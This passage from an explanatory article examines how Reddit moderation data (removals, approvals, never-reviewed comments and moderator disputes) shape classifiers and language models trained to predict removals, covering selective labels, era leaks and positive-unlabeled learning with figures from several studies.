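These scores are correlations, so they don't show that a phrase caused a removal. In r/fantasyfootball, phrases like "should I use" scored high. The subreddit bans separate threads about a user's own team, and people asking about their teams use such phrases. The same question may be allowed in the right thread, but the data did not include the thread. Kim and colleagues warn that models like theirs may learn such coincidences instead of what moderators intended.

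Their accuracy tests give a rough idea of how much removals depend on the community. They used 100 comments from each of 97 subreddits, split evenly between removed and retained. BERT, an older and fairly small language model from Google, had an AUC of 0.90 when they trained a separate copy for each subreddit. When they trained a single copy on many subreddits without labeling each comment's subreddit, the AUC was 0.80. So a model can predict many removals without being told the community, though it can sometimes guess the community from the topic.

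### How much of a removal can be put into words

Moderators may leave a criterion unwritten because they cannot put it into words or because they never got around to writing it down. Spangher and colleagues tested how much of a decision can be expressed in words. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including mathematics, journalism and humor, with records of which texts people accepted, rewarded or rejected. The records include removals on Reddit, which the researchers treat as evidence of what a community prefers.

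They predicted each kind of decision in three ways. The first used only programs that check things like length and layout. The second added rubrics: a language model judged each text against many criteria stated in words, and another model learned how much weight to give each judgment. The third was a language model with 8 billion parameters trained on the texts and decisions directly. If the third does much better than the second, something influences the decision that the rubrics leave out. The results for removals, as AUC, were:

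| Removals from | Programs | Programs and rubrics | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/Jokes | 0.603 | 0.904 | 0.923 |
| Five humor-related subreddits | 0.561 | 0.714 | 0.816 |
| Four subreddits for fiction and books | 0.551 | 0.606 | 0.889 |

On r/Jokes, the rubrics captured about 95% of the full model's advantage over guessing. The researchers call removals the most articulable verdicts in their dataset and attribute this to moderators enforcing posted norms. But the rubrics captured only about 68% of that advantage for the five humor subreddits and 27% for the other four.

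Much of that shortfall seems to come from combining communities. A single set of weights cannot represent a criterion that counts against a comment in one subreddit and hardly matters in another. When the researchers fitted the weights separately for each subreddit, the AUC for r/books rose to 0.837, and all nine subreddits did better than their combined group. However, r/gameofthrones reached only 0.696, so some of its moderators' criteria may be hard to state or missing from the rubrics.

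When a community's removals are articulable, meaning that stated criteria predict them almost as well as a model trained directly on them, a developer can read the criteria and drop the unsuitable ones, such as a norm against saying thanks. The subreddit's rules page alone might not have been enough to predict the removals, however. The researchers drew on a collection of more than 53,000 criteria from rubrics, professional guidance and community rules, and their model needed past removals to learn how much weight to give each one.

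The same project also shows how a classifier can appear to have learned a community's norms when it has partly learned to recognize when texts were written. For the nine subreddits, Spangher and colleagues took removed texts from Chandrasekharan and colleagues' collection, which covers most of a year, and gathered retained texts themselves. Their first set of retained texts covered only one to six days per subreddit, so a classifier could use references to current events to tell the two groups apart, a problem they call the "era leak". For example, a classifier trained on a year of removals from a baking subreddit and retained comments from only the week before Christmas would learn that comments about stollen are acceptable.

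They found the problem by training a simple classifier on short sequences of characters and checking which sequences it relied on. Several of these sequences referred to news from the days of collection. After they replaced the retained texts with a sample spread evenly over the whole period, the simple classifier's AUC fell from 0.806 to 0.760 for the humor subreddits and from 0.834 to 0.808 for the others. The full model's AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.03. The table above uses the corrected data.

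In this case, the leak accounted for only a small part of the model's performance, but nobody would have noticed it from the accuracy figures, because the test data had the same flaw as the training data. Kim and colleagues' data may have a milder version of the problem. Their removed comments span ten months, but their retained comments come from October and November 2016, around a US presidential election. Some of the phrase scores for political terms could reflect that difference in timing.

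### Whether giving a model the written rules is enough

An apparently simple solution is to put a community's rules in a language model's instructions and ask whether a comment breaks them. Reddit's Rules Hub uses this approach. The approach needs no record of past removals, and moderators can change a rule without retraining the model. Rules are also plentiful. The University of Washington's Allen School (2025) reports that its researchers analyzed over 67,000 rules from more than 5,000 subreddits over five years.

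Kim and colleagues tested the idea with ChatGPT. When they gave it only the comment, its F1 score was 0.56. Adding the subreddit's name raised the score to 0.70, but a version with the official rules scored 0.68 and also had a lower AUC (0.63 versus 0.72). The copies of BERT trained on each subreddit's own removals scored 0.81, although BERT is a far smaller model.

The averages hide some real benefits. The researchers list five subreddits where training on past removals had a large advantage over ChatGPT, and the rules helped in all of them:

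| Subreddit | ChatGPT with the name | ChatGPT with the rules | BERT trained on past removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/churning | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| r/conspiracy | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| r/DIY | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| r/fantasyfootball | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| r/Games | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Kim and colleagues give two reasons why the rules did not help more overall. ChatGPT already detects common violations, such as insults and spam, without the rules, and the wording of more specific rules often does not show what moderators remove.

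The test may have understated how much the rules help a model predict removals. The comments dated from 2016 and 2017, and the researchers collected the rules through Reddit's official interface, so some rules may have changed in between. The researchers also asked ChatGPT different questions. When they gave it only the subreddit's name, they asked whether moderators would remove the comment, but when they gave it the rules, they asked whether the comment was prohibited. Such differences can matter, since Alipour and colleagues tried eleven ways of asking language models for a decision and found that the format affected the results, though less so for larger models. Current models are much more capable than the one in this test and would probably interpret rules better, but they still could not infer from the rules alone that r/Games moderators remove criticism of game companies.

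Models also need context. In the NormVio study, adding the community and the earlier conversation as input improved the best model by nearly 50% over models without them.

Other systems combine rules with past decisions. *Asking For It* (Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, 2025) presents ModQ, which takes all of a community's rules as input and picks the one that best applies to a comment. A moderator can therefore change the rules without first collecting new removals. ModQ's training data comes from moderation on Reddit and on Lemmy, a similar network with public moderation logs, and gives the model examples of how moderators interpret rules.

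*SLM-Mod* (2024) instead adapts small language models to individual subreddits. These models had better accuracy and recall (sensitivity) than large general ones, but slightly lower precision. The lower precision could matter more in practice than in a test, since moderators would leave up most comments on a typical subreddit.

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, organized a competition on the data-science site Kaggle. According to TheJoAI's *Jigsaw*, a summary of the task, contestants received moderated Reddit comments together with hypothetical rules, and their programs had to estimate the probability that a comment broke a given rule. This is different from predicting a removal, because a comment can break a rule and stay up if no moderator saw it or if the moderators rarely enforce that rule.

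The difference also affects how to read the tests above, which all treat removals as the correct answers. Samory and colleagues note that communities enforce their rules inconsistently. If a subreddit bans self-promotion but its moderators usually let regular members mention their own blogs, a model that applies the rule to everyone will lose points. A low score can therefore mean that the model misunderstood the rule or applied it more strictly than the moderators did.

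## Why content left in place is not the same as approved content

In most datasets of removals, the "retained" group combines comments that moderators decided to keep with far more comments that have no recorded decision. A model trained on these labels learns partly what moderators object to and partly what comes to their attention.

### Review and judgment

Call a comment "reviewed" if at least one moderator or bot recorded a decision on it. The probability of removal then has two factors:

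P(removed | text) = P(reviewed | text) × P(removed | reviewed, text)

When moderators remove comments only after reviewing them, the probability that a comment is removed equals the probability that it is reviewed multiplied by the probability that it is removed once reviewed. The first factor reflects what draws moderators' attention, and the second reflects their judgment. A classifier trained on removed and retained comments estimates only the product of the two.

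Suppose a baking subreddit receives 10,000 insults and 10,000 disguised ads for flour. Moderators remove half of the insults and half of the ads they review. But readers report insults more often, so moderators review 10% of the insults and only 2% of the ads.

| | Insults | Disguised ads |
|---|---|---|
| Posted | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Reviewed | 1,000 | 200 |
| Removed | 500 | 100 |
| Approved | 500 | 100 |
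| Never reviewed | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Share of all comments removed | 5% | 1% |

The classifier would learn to score insults at 5% and ads at 1%, as if moderators objected to insults five times as much. If moderators became stricter about ads and removed 80% of those they reviewed, they would still remove only 1.6% of all ads, because they review only 2% of them. The classifier would then score ads below insults even though moderators objected more to ads.

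Training on equal numbers of removed and retained comments would raise the scores for both insults and ads, but insults would still score higher. If a developer paired the 600 removed comments with 600 retained ones chosen at random, about 63% of the insults in the training set would be labeled "removed", compared with about 25% of the ads.

Training on removed and approved comments would give the right answer here, 50% for both, because the example assumes the ads moderators reviewed were typical of all the ads. In practice, readers probably report the most blatant ads first.

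A comment can also count as reviewed without anyone having read it. Alipour and colleagues found that almost 40% of the comments in their logs were there because moderators had put the whole conversation under review. Bots make review and removal even harder to separate. AutoModerator checks every comment but logs only those that match a rule, so if the rule hides every match, the bot's word list determines both which comments count as reviewed and which are hidden.

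### How much rule-breaking stays up

Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, estimated how many comments moderators miss. They used the eight macro norms that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had identified, with slightly broader definitions of two of them, and studied 97 of the same 100 subreddits. (The other three no longer existed.)

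Researchers sampled 5,000 comments that were still up in each subreddit and ran 97 classifiers on them, each trained on one subreddit's removals. They flagged a comment if at least 80 classifiers predicted its removal. Paid annotators who had passed a test then reviewed a sample of the flagged comments and judged that about one in five broke a norm. One of the researchers also checked comments below the threshold and found that about 1% broke a norm.

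In r/videos, the classifiers flagged about 25% of comments. Applying the violation rates of 20% for flagged comments and 1% for the rest gives 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.01, or 5.75%, close to the subreddit's final estimate of 5.95%. Across all 97 subreddits, 6.25% of the comments still up from 2016–17 broke at least one of the norms, as did 4.28% of those from December 2020. Moderators had removed only 4.86% of all violating comments in the earlier period and 10.54% in the later one.

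In 2016–17, about twenty violating comments stayed up for each one that moderators removed. In training data with the natural mix of comments from that period, about 95% of these violations would be labeled as acceptable.

The removal rate doesn't show whether moderators missed or tolerated the violations that stayed up. A rate of about 5% could mean that they reviewed about 5% of violations and removed all of those, or that they reviewed about 10% and removed half. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some subreddits choose to allow vulgar or sexual comments, so some of what stayed up was acceptable where it appeared.

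Removal rates for different norms are just as ambiguous. In 2016–17, moderators removed about 35% of links to pornography, 26% of comments abusing or criticizing moderators, and 4% of comments with misogynistic or vulgar slurs. They may have been less tolerant of criticism than of slurs, or more likely to see it.

### What brings a comment to a moderator's attention

User reports are one of the main ways comments reach moderators, and they depend on who reads a comment and what those readers dislike. An insult that might collect several reports within minutes in a busy thread may go unread in an abandoned one. Review also depends on how much time moderators have. Park and colleagues found fewer violations left up in subreddits with more moderators per comment, although other differences between the subreddits could explain this correlation.

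A queued comment's chances of being reviewed depend on how moderators work through the queue. In Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey of 110 moderators, just over half of those who used the queue said they went straight through it at least some of the time. Others started with posts, because more people see them, or with comments, because they are more likely to contain personal attacks. Some started with items reported by users and others with items caught by filters. The order matters little if the team clears the queue every day, but one respondent said their team almost always had a backlog. Some moderators also skip items they are unsure about and leave them for a colleague. If no colleague reviews such an item, it ends up in the data looking like an ordinary retained comment.

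Keyword filters select comments by spelling. Alipour and colleagues describe a comment that AutoModerator removed because the "tren" in "entrenched" matched a filter enforcing a ban on transgender topics. Other filters, such as Reddit's Crowd Control, select comments by the age or karma of the author's account.

Users can also manipulate the process. In brigading, a group from one subreddit goes to another to disrupt or steer its discussions, and its members can report comments they dislike as well as post their own. Some moderators in the survey asked for better ways to detect coordinated or abusive reporting, but the survey did not measure how common it is. False reports make moderators more likely to review a comment. Alipour and colleagues' logs include "with 10+ reports" as a reason for removal. If a team removes anything with that many reports, ten hostile readers might be enough to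 get a comment labeled "removed".

### Selective labels

Researchers in other fields have studied this problem as "selective labels", meaning labels that exist only for cases somebody chose to examine. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if the judge releases them. Released defendants aren't a random sample, because judges try to release the people they expect to come back. A model that predicts well for released defendants may do badly for those kept in jail.

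The paper proposes a test called contraction, which uses differences in judges' leniency. It starts with the cases of a lenient judge, who released most defendants, so most outcomes are known. The model then picks additional defendants to detain from those the judge released, until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. The model has done better than the stricter judge if fewer of the defendants it releases fail to appear.

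An equivalent test for moderation would need a team that had made a decision on nearly every comment. Such teams may exist. Alipour and colleagues quote a bot's notice saying its subreddit was filtering all comments by default, so moderators presumably had to approve each one before others could see it. That subreddit's log would show what moderators think of ordinary comments as well as suspicious ones.

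Moderation data have a further problem that the bail data do not. A researcher knows that the outcome for a jailed defendant is missing, but a dataset of removals fills in the missing decisions with "retained". The closest parallel is in medicine. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, describe hospital datasets in which patients who never had a laboratory test count as healthy. If y is 1 for a patient who has the illness and t is 1 for a patient who had the test, the recorded label is

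recorded label = y × t

Here, a sick patient without a test gets the same 0 as a healthy one. The formula fits moderation if y is 1 for a comment that a moderator would remove on review and t is 1 for a comment that somebody reviewed. (Chang and Wiens are mainly concerned with unequal testing of social groups, which has a counterpart in unequal review.)

One way to avoid the false zeros is to train only on reviewed cases, but this requires two assumptions, both of which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states formally:

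- **Missing at random:** among comments that look the same in the data, those that moderators reviewed are no more or less objectionable than the rest.
- **Overlap:** every comment has some chance of review.

The assumption that data are missing at random is doubtful because moderators and readers know things that the dataset leaves out. More than 84% of the moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey at least sometimes left the queue to look for more context, such as the rest of the thread or the author's history. Suppose readers report a known troll's comments more often, and moderators give the troll less benefit of the doubt. A model trained only on the text will attribute both effects to the troll's choice of words. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden influences leads to misleading tests as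 well as inaccurate predictions. The tests mislead because their data come from the same decision system that the developer hopes to improve, as D'Amour explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025).

Overlap is the assumption that every kind of case has some chance of being labeled. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this assumption as rarely reasonable, since some cases are so obvious to the people deciding that they never produce a label. On Reddit, hardly anybody reports a comment like "Thanks, I'll try this tonight", so a model trained only on reviewed comments has few such examples and little basis for predicting what moderators would do with them.

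### Treating retained comments as unlabeled

Another approach is to keep the retained comments in the training data without labeling them acceptable. Positive-unlabeled learning is a set of methods for data in which some positive examples are labeled and the rest is an unlabeled mixture of positives and negatives. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, developed their version for a database of proteins involved in signaling across cell membranes. Biologists had listed the proteins they knew belonged in the database, but nobody had listed the ones that didn't, and some of the unlisted proteins belonged but hadn't been identified yet.

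In moderation, the positives are comments that a moderator would remove on review (y = 1), and the labeled positives are the ones that moderators did remove (s = 1). Elkan and Noto assume that every positive has the same chance c of getting a label, whatever its features x. They call this "selected completely at random". Since only positives can get a label, it follows that

P(s = 1 | x) = c × P(y = 1 | x)

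so dividing an ordinary classifier's scores by c gives the probabilities the developer wants. This is the earlier identity with a constant rate of review. If the assumption holds, treating retained comments as negatives makes every score too low by the same factor but leaves the ranking correct.

Elkan and Noto estimate c, the fraction of positives that are labeled, by averaging the classifier's scores for labeled positives that it did not see in training. In an artificial dataset where they had labeled 20% of the positives, this gave an estimate of 19.28%. But the method needs regions where nearly every example is positive, and comments that moderators remove only half the time don't provide one. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) mentions a simpler option, labeling a small random sample. For a subreddit, that would mean asking moderators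 to judge a few hundred randomly chosen comments.

Even a perfect estimate of c would not correct the scores for the invented baking subreddit. Its moderators would remove 10,000 comments on review, 5,000 insults and 5,000 ads, but they removed only 600, so c is 6%. Dividing by 6% raises the score for insults from 5% to 83% and the score for ads from 1% to 17%, when both should be 50%.

Real moderation data also violate the assumption. *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (2023) explains that the assumption fails when labeled and unlabeled positives contain different proportions of the same subtypes. Park and colleagues' results show this pattern, since a link to pornography was about eight times as likely to be removed as a misogynistic or vulgar slur.

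A weaker assumption, "selected at random", lets the chance of a label vary with an example's recorded features. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) describes it as much more realistic. But a developer then has to estimate a separate review rate for each kind of comment, and removals alone show only the chance that a moderator reviews a comment multiplied by the chance that the moderator then decides to remove it. A moderation log can separate the two because it also records approvals.

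### What moderators approve

Samory used public moderation logs to find out what approved comments look like and what happens when researchers leave them out. The logs covered over 4 million actions in more than 400 subreddits over two years. Samory kept 49 English-language subreddits with at least 100 approved and 100 removed comments each, and dropped comments shorter than 50 characters. This length cutoff would have excluded short insults, many slurs and much of the spam.

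The approved comments were often argumentative. Samory sorted them into eight topics, including sarcasm, swearing, race and gender, political ideology, and complaints about moderation. One approved comment read, "Time for the mods to delete every single post again."

Samory then compared approved, removed and never-reviewed comments, using up to 500 of each from every subreddit. Software scored the comments for toxicity and counted words associated with anger, swearing, sex and other categories. On most of these measures, approved comments fell between the other two groups, closer to the removed ones. They were angrier and more toxic than never-reviewed comments. But they also had the most complex prose and the highest vote scores of the three groups, which suggests that many were forceful arguments that readers liked.

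The resemblance was mostly in tone. When Samory compared the comments by meaning, approved comments in two-thirds of the subreddits had closer nearest matches among never-reviewed comments than among removed ones. When Samory used random comments instead of the nearest matches, the subreddits split about evenly between the two groups.

To test the effect on classifiers, Samory trained two for each subreddit. One learned to distinguish removed comments from never-reviewed ones, as most earlier research had done. The other learned to distinguish removed comments from approved ones. All training and test sets contained equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The medians across subreddits were:

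| Training data | Accuracy on removed vs. never-reviewed | Accuracy on removed vs. approved | Share of unfamiliar acceptable comments recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed and never-reviewed | 74% | 58% | 46% (approved) |
| Removed and approved | 60% | 66% | 59% (never-reviewed) |

The usual method therefore performs much better on its own test than on moderators' actual decisions. A classifier that scored 74% on the usual test would have removed 54% of the comments that moderators had approved. It still did better than guessing overall, since an accuracy of 58% implies that it caught roughly 70% of the removed comments. But it flagged most of the comments moderators had reviewed, whether they had approved or removed them, as one would expect if it had partly learned to predict which comments moderators would review.

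Approved comments were more likely to be misclassified if they contained toxic language, swearing or sexual references, or used "you" a lot. But these features explained only a small part of the errors (a pseudo-R² of 0.05, where 1 would be a complete explanation).

The classifiers trained only on reviewed comments recognized 59% of never-reviewed comments as acceptable, so they would have removed about two in five of the ordinary comments that make up most of a subreddit. Some of these may have deserved removal, but most probably did not, judging by Park and colleagues' figures. A developer who wants to run a classifier on everything people post probably needs to train it on both approved and never-reviewed comments, labeled separately.

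### Substitutes for missing approvals

Most researchers can't see which comments moderators approved, so Samory tested whether some never-reviewed comments could substitute for approved ones. Samory trained each classifier on removed comments and one type of substitute, then tested how well it distinguished removed comments from approved ones. The baseline classifier, which used random never-reviewed comments as the substitute, was 58% accurate and recognized 46% of approved comments.

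The best substitutes for approved comments were the comments with the lowest vote scores, which gave 59% accuracy and 54% recognition of approved comments. This was surprising, since approved comments tend to have high scores. Comments similar in meaning to removed ones did almost as well, with 59% and 53%. The highest-scoring comments gave similar accuracy to the lowest-scoring ones but lower recognition. Comments by people who had previously had something removed gave lower accuracy than random ones. Highly toxic comments did worst, probably because many were violations that no moderator had seen.

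Even the best substitutes improved accuracy by only one percentage point. If the classifier recognized 54% of approved comments and was right 59% of the time overall, it must have caught about 64% of removed comments, down from about 70% with random substitutes. These figures are rough because they combine medians. Most of the gain in recognizing approved comments therefore came from classifying more comments as approved overall, rather than from better predicting which ones moderators would keep.

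### Tests with language models

Samory's classifiers were simple even by 2021 standards. They weighed the words in a comment but ignored their order, so they could not distinguish an insult from a complaint about being insulted. The subreddits were also unusual because their moderators volunteered to publish their logs and many of their users were interested in censorship.

Alipour and colleagues later tested six language models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash, on approvals and removals from 24 subreddits with public logs. The models received each comment along with the subreddit's name, description and rules. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, had a macro-F1 score of 0.61 on undisputed decisions by human moderators, compared with about 0.50 for guessing. This suggests that the simplicity of Samory's classifiers was not the only reason they struggled to separate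 approved from removed comments. But the models were not trained on the subreddits' past decisions, and the test did not include never-reviewed comments, so it does not show how much training on such comments would harm a modern model. Newer, stronger models may also do better.

Some newer systems still rely on old removal data. *MoMoE* (2025) tests a moderation system built from language models on 30 subreddits, chosen from a collection of removals released in 2019 because the tests required "ground truth removal labels". Samory cites that collection as an example of moderation data without approvals. A system can score well on such data by predicting which comments moderators will review, even if it predicts their decisions poorly.

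## How often moderators disagree, with each other and with bots

A log that includes approvals shows what moderators decided about a comment, not just whether they noticed it. But each entry records the decision of one moderator or bot, and another moderator might have decided differently. Logs sometimes contain opposite decisions about the same comment, which gives some idea of how often this happens.

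### Disputes in 24 subreddits

Alipour and colleagues counted these disputed cases in five years of public logs from 24 subreddits. The logs contained 4,272,178 approvals and removals of about 3.7 million comments. Bots took 44.1% of these actions and humans the rest. Disputed cases accounted for 13.54% of the actions, which the researchers describe as one in seven moderation cases.

The share of comments must be lower than that, because a disputed case contains at least two actions. The 578,251 actions in disputes can therefore cover at most about 289,000 comments, or 7.8% of the total.

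Even this figure may be too high for Reddit as a whole. The subreddits had chosen to publish their logs, and most, like r/conspiracy and r/socialism, covered politics or other controversial subjects. The researchers also included only subreddits with at least 250 disputed cases that ended in approval and 250 that ended in removal, which excluded communities where moderators seldom reverse decisions.

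Some disputes involve no disagreement about a comment. When an argument gets out of hand, one moderator may hide the whole thread and another may restore it the next morning. The log then holds opposite decisions on every comment in the thread, even though the two moderators may have agreed about all of them. Alipour and colleagues attribute about 40% of the log to bulk actions of this general kind, so they could account for many of the disputes.

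Most disputes began with a bot and ended with a human:

| First decision by | Last decision by | Share of disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Bot | Human | 87.00% |
| Human | Human | 7.79% |
| Bot | Bot | 4.47% |
| Human | Bot | 0.73% |

In disputes, the first decision was a removal 95% of the time when a bot made it and an approval 69% of the time when a human did. In the typical dispute, therefore, a person restores something a bot removed.

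Alipour and colleagues also report that 46% of disputed cases involved at least one bot and 54% involved only humans. These figures and the table's can't both be shares of disputes, because a dispute involving only humans has to begin and end with a human, and only 7.79% of the disputes in the table did.

The 46% and 54% would make sense as the shares of actions that bots and humans took in disputes. When a person reverses a bot, each contributes one action, so the split should be nearly even. If every dispute had two actions, the table would put the split at 48% bots and 52% humans, close to the reported figures. This is only an inference, but if it is right, bots took part in at least 92% of disputes, rather than the "almost half" in the paper's abstract.

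These percentages cover only disputes, so they don't show that bots are usually wrong. Bots took about 1.9 million actions, and people directly reversed at most 235,000 of their removals, or about one bot action in eight. These figures don't show how many of the other removals a person checked.

When human moderators disagreed, the more experienced one tended to prevail. In 11,587 pairs of opposite decisions, the person who reversed the first decision had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average (95% confidence interval, 37 to 65 days). Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators, but senior moderators may simply feel freer to overrule newcomers than newcomers do to overrule them. The difference is also small for a group whose start dates go back to 2012. The researchers could find start dates for only 60% of the human moderators.

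Using the last action as ground truth has a similar weakness. The last action matches what readers eventually saw, but it is last only because nobody acted after it. If the moderator who approved "Just buy a loaf, you muppet" had come back a day later and approved it again, the label would have changed even though the text, the rules and the team stayed the same.

### Which comments moderators dispute

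About 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments had a reason in the log that the researchers could interpret. They excluded reviews of whole threads and compared the reasons for disputed and undisputed decisions. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading were also more common in disputes, while formatting violations made up about 11% of undisputed cases. Formatting violations, such as overlong titles, are easier to agree on than trolling, which requires moderators to judge whether somebody is being sincere.

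Many disputes began with a crude keyword filter. AutoModerator hid a joke about body fat because the author used "europoor", a word on a list meant to catch racism, and a moderator restored the joke. In political subreddits, AutoModerator also removed comments in which people called themselves idiots, but moderators rarely reversed these removals. So an undisputed removal by a bot doesn't show that the moderators agreed with it. Two subreddits could produce opposite labels for the same harmless joke because moderators in only one of them reverse the filter's mistakes.

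To measure how well the text of a comment predicts the final decision, Alipour and colleagues trained a classifier on a sample with equal numbers of approvals and removals. They gave each comment a score:

PVI = log₂ P(final decision | text) − log₂ P(final decision)

PVI stands for pointwise V-information. The first term uses the probability the classifier assigns to the actual decision when given the comment's text, and the second uses the probability it assigns without the text, which is about 50% in this sample. A positive score means the text helped the classifier predict the decision. Moderators eventually removed one disputed comment, "I had my doubts, but after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment". Its score was −2.887, so the classifier had assigned removal a probability of only about 7%.

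Decisions by human moderators were harder to predict when other human moderators disputed them. Disputes involving bots were easier to predict, probably because the comment was obviously fine to the person who reversed the bot. Undisputed decisions by bots were also hard to predict, perhaps because many depended on things outside the text, such as the age of the commenter's account.

Language models followed the same pattern. The table gives macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals) for two of the six models tested. Guessing would score about 0.50.

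| Type of case | Llama 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Disputed, at least one bot | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Disputed, humans only | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Undisputed, at least one bot | 0.51 | 0.39 |

On disputes between humans, none of the six models scored above 0.52.

This is partly due to how the test defines a correct answer. In a human dispute, at least one moderator approved the comment and at least one removed it, but only the last decision counted as correct. If there were just two decisions, a model that always agreed with the first moderator would get every case wrong. Current models are stronger than those tested and would probably do better on undisputed cases, but they would still have little basis for predicting from the text which of two moderators acted last.

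### Why logs understate disagreement

Most comments in a log have only one decision, and one decision can't conflict with itself. The share of comments with a recorded dispute is roughly

share disputed = share that a second moderator decides × share of those decisions that differ

Suppose a second moderator rules on 5% of the comments a colleague has already handled and reaches the opposite decision on 20% of those. The log will show disputes on 1% of comments, although the moderators disagree about many more.

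In Alipour and colleagues' logs, disputes that began and ended with a human covered at most 0.6% of the comments. A few more human disagreements are hidden in disputes that began with a bot, as with the baker's reply. But moderators on a team seldom look at each other's decisions. In *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a moderator of r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, said that "very rarely are the other moderators going to even be aware" of a colleague's decision.

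The cases that get a second look aren't a random sample. Commenters complain about some removals and accept others, and readers may report a comment again after a moderator has approved it. The cases the second moderator sees are therefore probably more contentious than those the first sees.

Measuring disagreement directly requires asking several moderators about the same comments. In *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) asked 4 of that subreddit's 19 moderators to judge 134 old comments, with two moderators per comment. The moderators disagreed with each other on 14% of the comments according to the paper's results section, or 16% according to its discussion section. They disagreed with the subreddit's original decision 26% of the time.

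These rates probably don't apply to ordinary comments. The researchers chose most of the sample from comments that users had reported or moderators had removed, and included only 20 that had been neither reported nor removed. The sample is also small, so chance alone could move the 14% by about six percentage points either way.

The paper doesn't settle why the original decisions stood out. The four volunteers may have thought more alike than the whole team did. They also saw only the comment, the one it replied to and the original post, while the original moderator could have looked up the commenter's history.

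An earlier audit of another large subreddit, by Lucas, Alm and Bailey (2019), found more disagreement. *Venire* reports that the subreddit's moderators gave opposite answers on 23% of the 222 comments that two of them had judged.

### From agreement to error

A developer usually wants to know how many labels are wrong, which is different from how often moderators disagree. Suppose that every comment has a correct answer and that each moderator independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two moderators agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − e)², or if both are wrong, which has probability e². Their rate of agreement is therefore

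a = (1 − e)² + e²

If moderators are right more often than not, solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

When two moderators agree 80% of the time, each is wrong about 11% of the time (e ≈ 0.11). This error rate is lower than their 20% disagreement rate because a mistake by either moderator usually produces a disagreement.

| Comparison | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two r/changemyview moderators | 86% | 8% |
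| Invented example | 80% | 11% |
| Two moderators in Lucas, Alm and Bailey's audit | 77% | 13% |

The true error rate could be higher. The formula assumes that all comments are equally difficult. If moderators instead always got 60% of comments right and could only guess on the other 40%, they would still agree 80% of the time (60% plus half of 40%), but each would be wrong about 20% of comments, almost twice what the formula implies. Shared mistakes have the same effect. If two moderators misread a comment because neither has seen the rest of the thread, they agree and are both wrong.

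The error rate also limits how well a test can measure a model's accuracy. If 11% of the recorded decisions are wrong, a model that is always right will match the record only 89% of the time. A model could score higher only by matching some of the moderators' mistakes.

### When nobody is wrong

This calculation assumes that there is a correct answer. The same formula applies to a large team whose members never make mistakes but disagree about what to remove. If 11% of them think a comment should be removed and 89% think it should stay, two members chosen at random will agree about 80% of the time. Here e is the size of the minority, and calling it an error rate means deciding that the majority is right by definition.

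A developer could partly determine why moderators disagree by asking them about the same comments again a few weeks later. If they change their answers, many of the disagreements are probably slips or guesses, but if each moderator repeats their earlier answer, they are applying different standards.

Contested rules are common on r/changemyview, so it would be misleading to call many of the disagreements there errors. One rule bans accusing others of arguing in bad faith. A moderator told Koshy and colleagues that the team adopted it because so many users did not think such accusations were inherently rude. Someone who would leave such an accusation up may understand the comment but object to the rule.

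More often, users accepted the rules but not the way moderators applied them. In the same study's survey of 798 users, average support for the five rules ranged from 3.5 to 4.5 out of 5. Each user then judged five reported comments, and the researchers compared these judgments with the moderators' decisions. The estimated correlation was between 0.15 and 0.45, depending on the rule, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Users also expected moderators to be more lenient than they were. They predicted removal for 39% of the comments reported for not challenging the original poster, but moderators had removed 80%.

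Reading the rules didn't solve the problem. After the researchers showed users the rules and asked which comments broke them, the users found violations at a rate closer to the moderators' actual removal rate, but the correlations hardly improved. They were now about as strict as the moderators without being strict about the same comments. The researchers suggest that the rules may have no single clear reading. Users also disagreed with each other on 30% of the comments, so there was no united community for the moderators to contradict. (Reported comments are likely to be more divisive than most, since the author thought the comment was acceptable and at least one reader did not.)

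Paid moderators' decisions aren't a neutral standard either. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared three sets of decisions about ten real comments from AOL's website, where OpenWeb runs the comment sections. An automated system decided whether to publish each comment immediately or hold it for approval, and a professional moderator made the final decision. Later, 863 registered users said whether they would keep or remove each comment.

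Users would have kept 66% of the comments, while the professionals published half of them. Users' decisions matched the automated system's 65% of the time but the professionals' only 54% of the time. After correcting for chance, users' agreement was 0.19 with the system and 0.09 with the professionals, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The system and the professionals agreed on six of the ten comments. With so few comments, the exact figures could easily differ in another sample. Users also saw the comments without context.

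In about 35% of their decisions to keep a comment, users said that it was toxic, but not enough to justify removing it. These cases make up 23% of all the decisions in the survey. If a developer used the decisions to train a toxicity filter, these comments would be labeled acceptable. The labels would be wrong about toxicity even though the users meant to keep the comments.

### Sending likely disagreements to a panel

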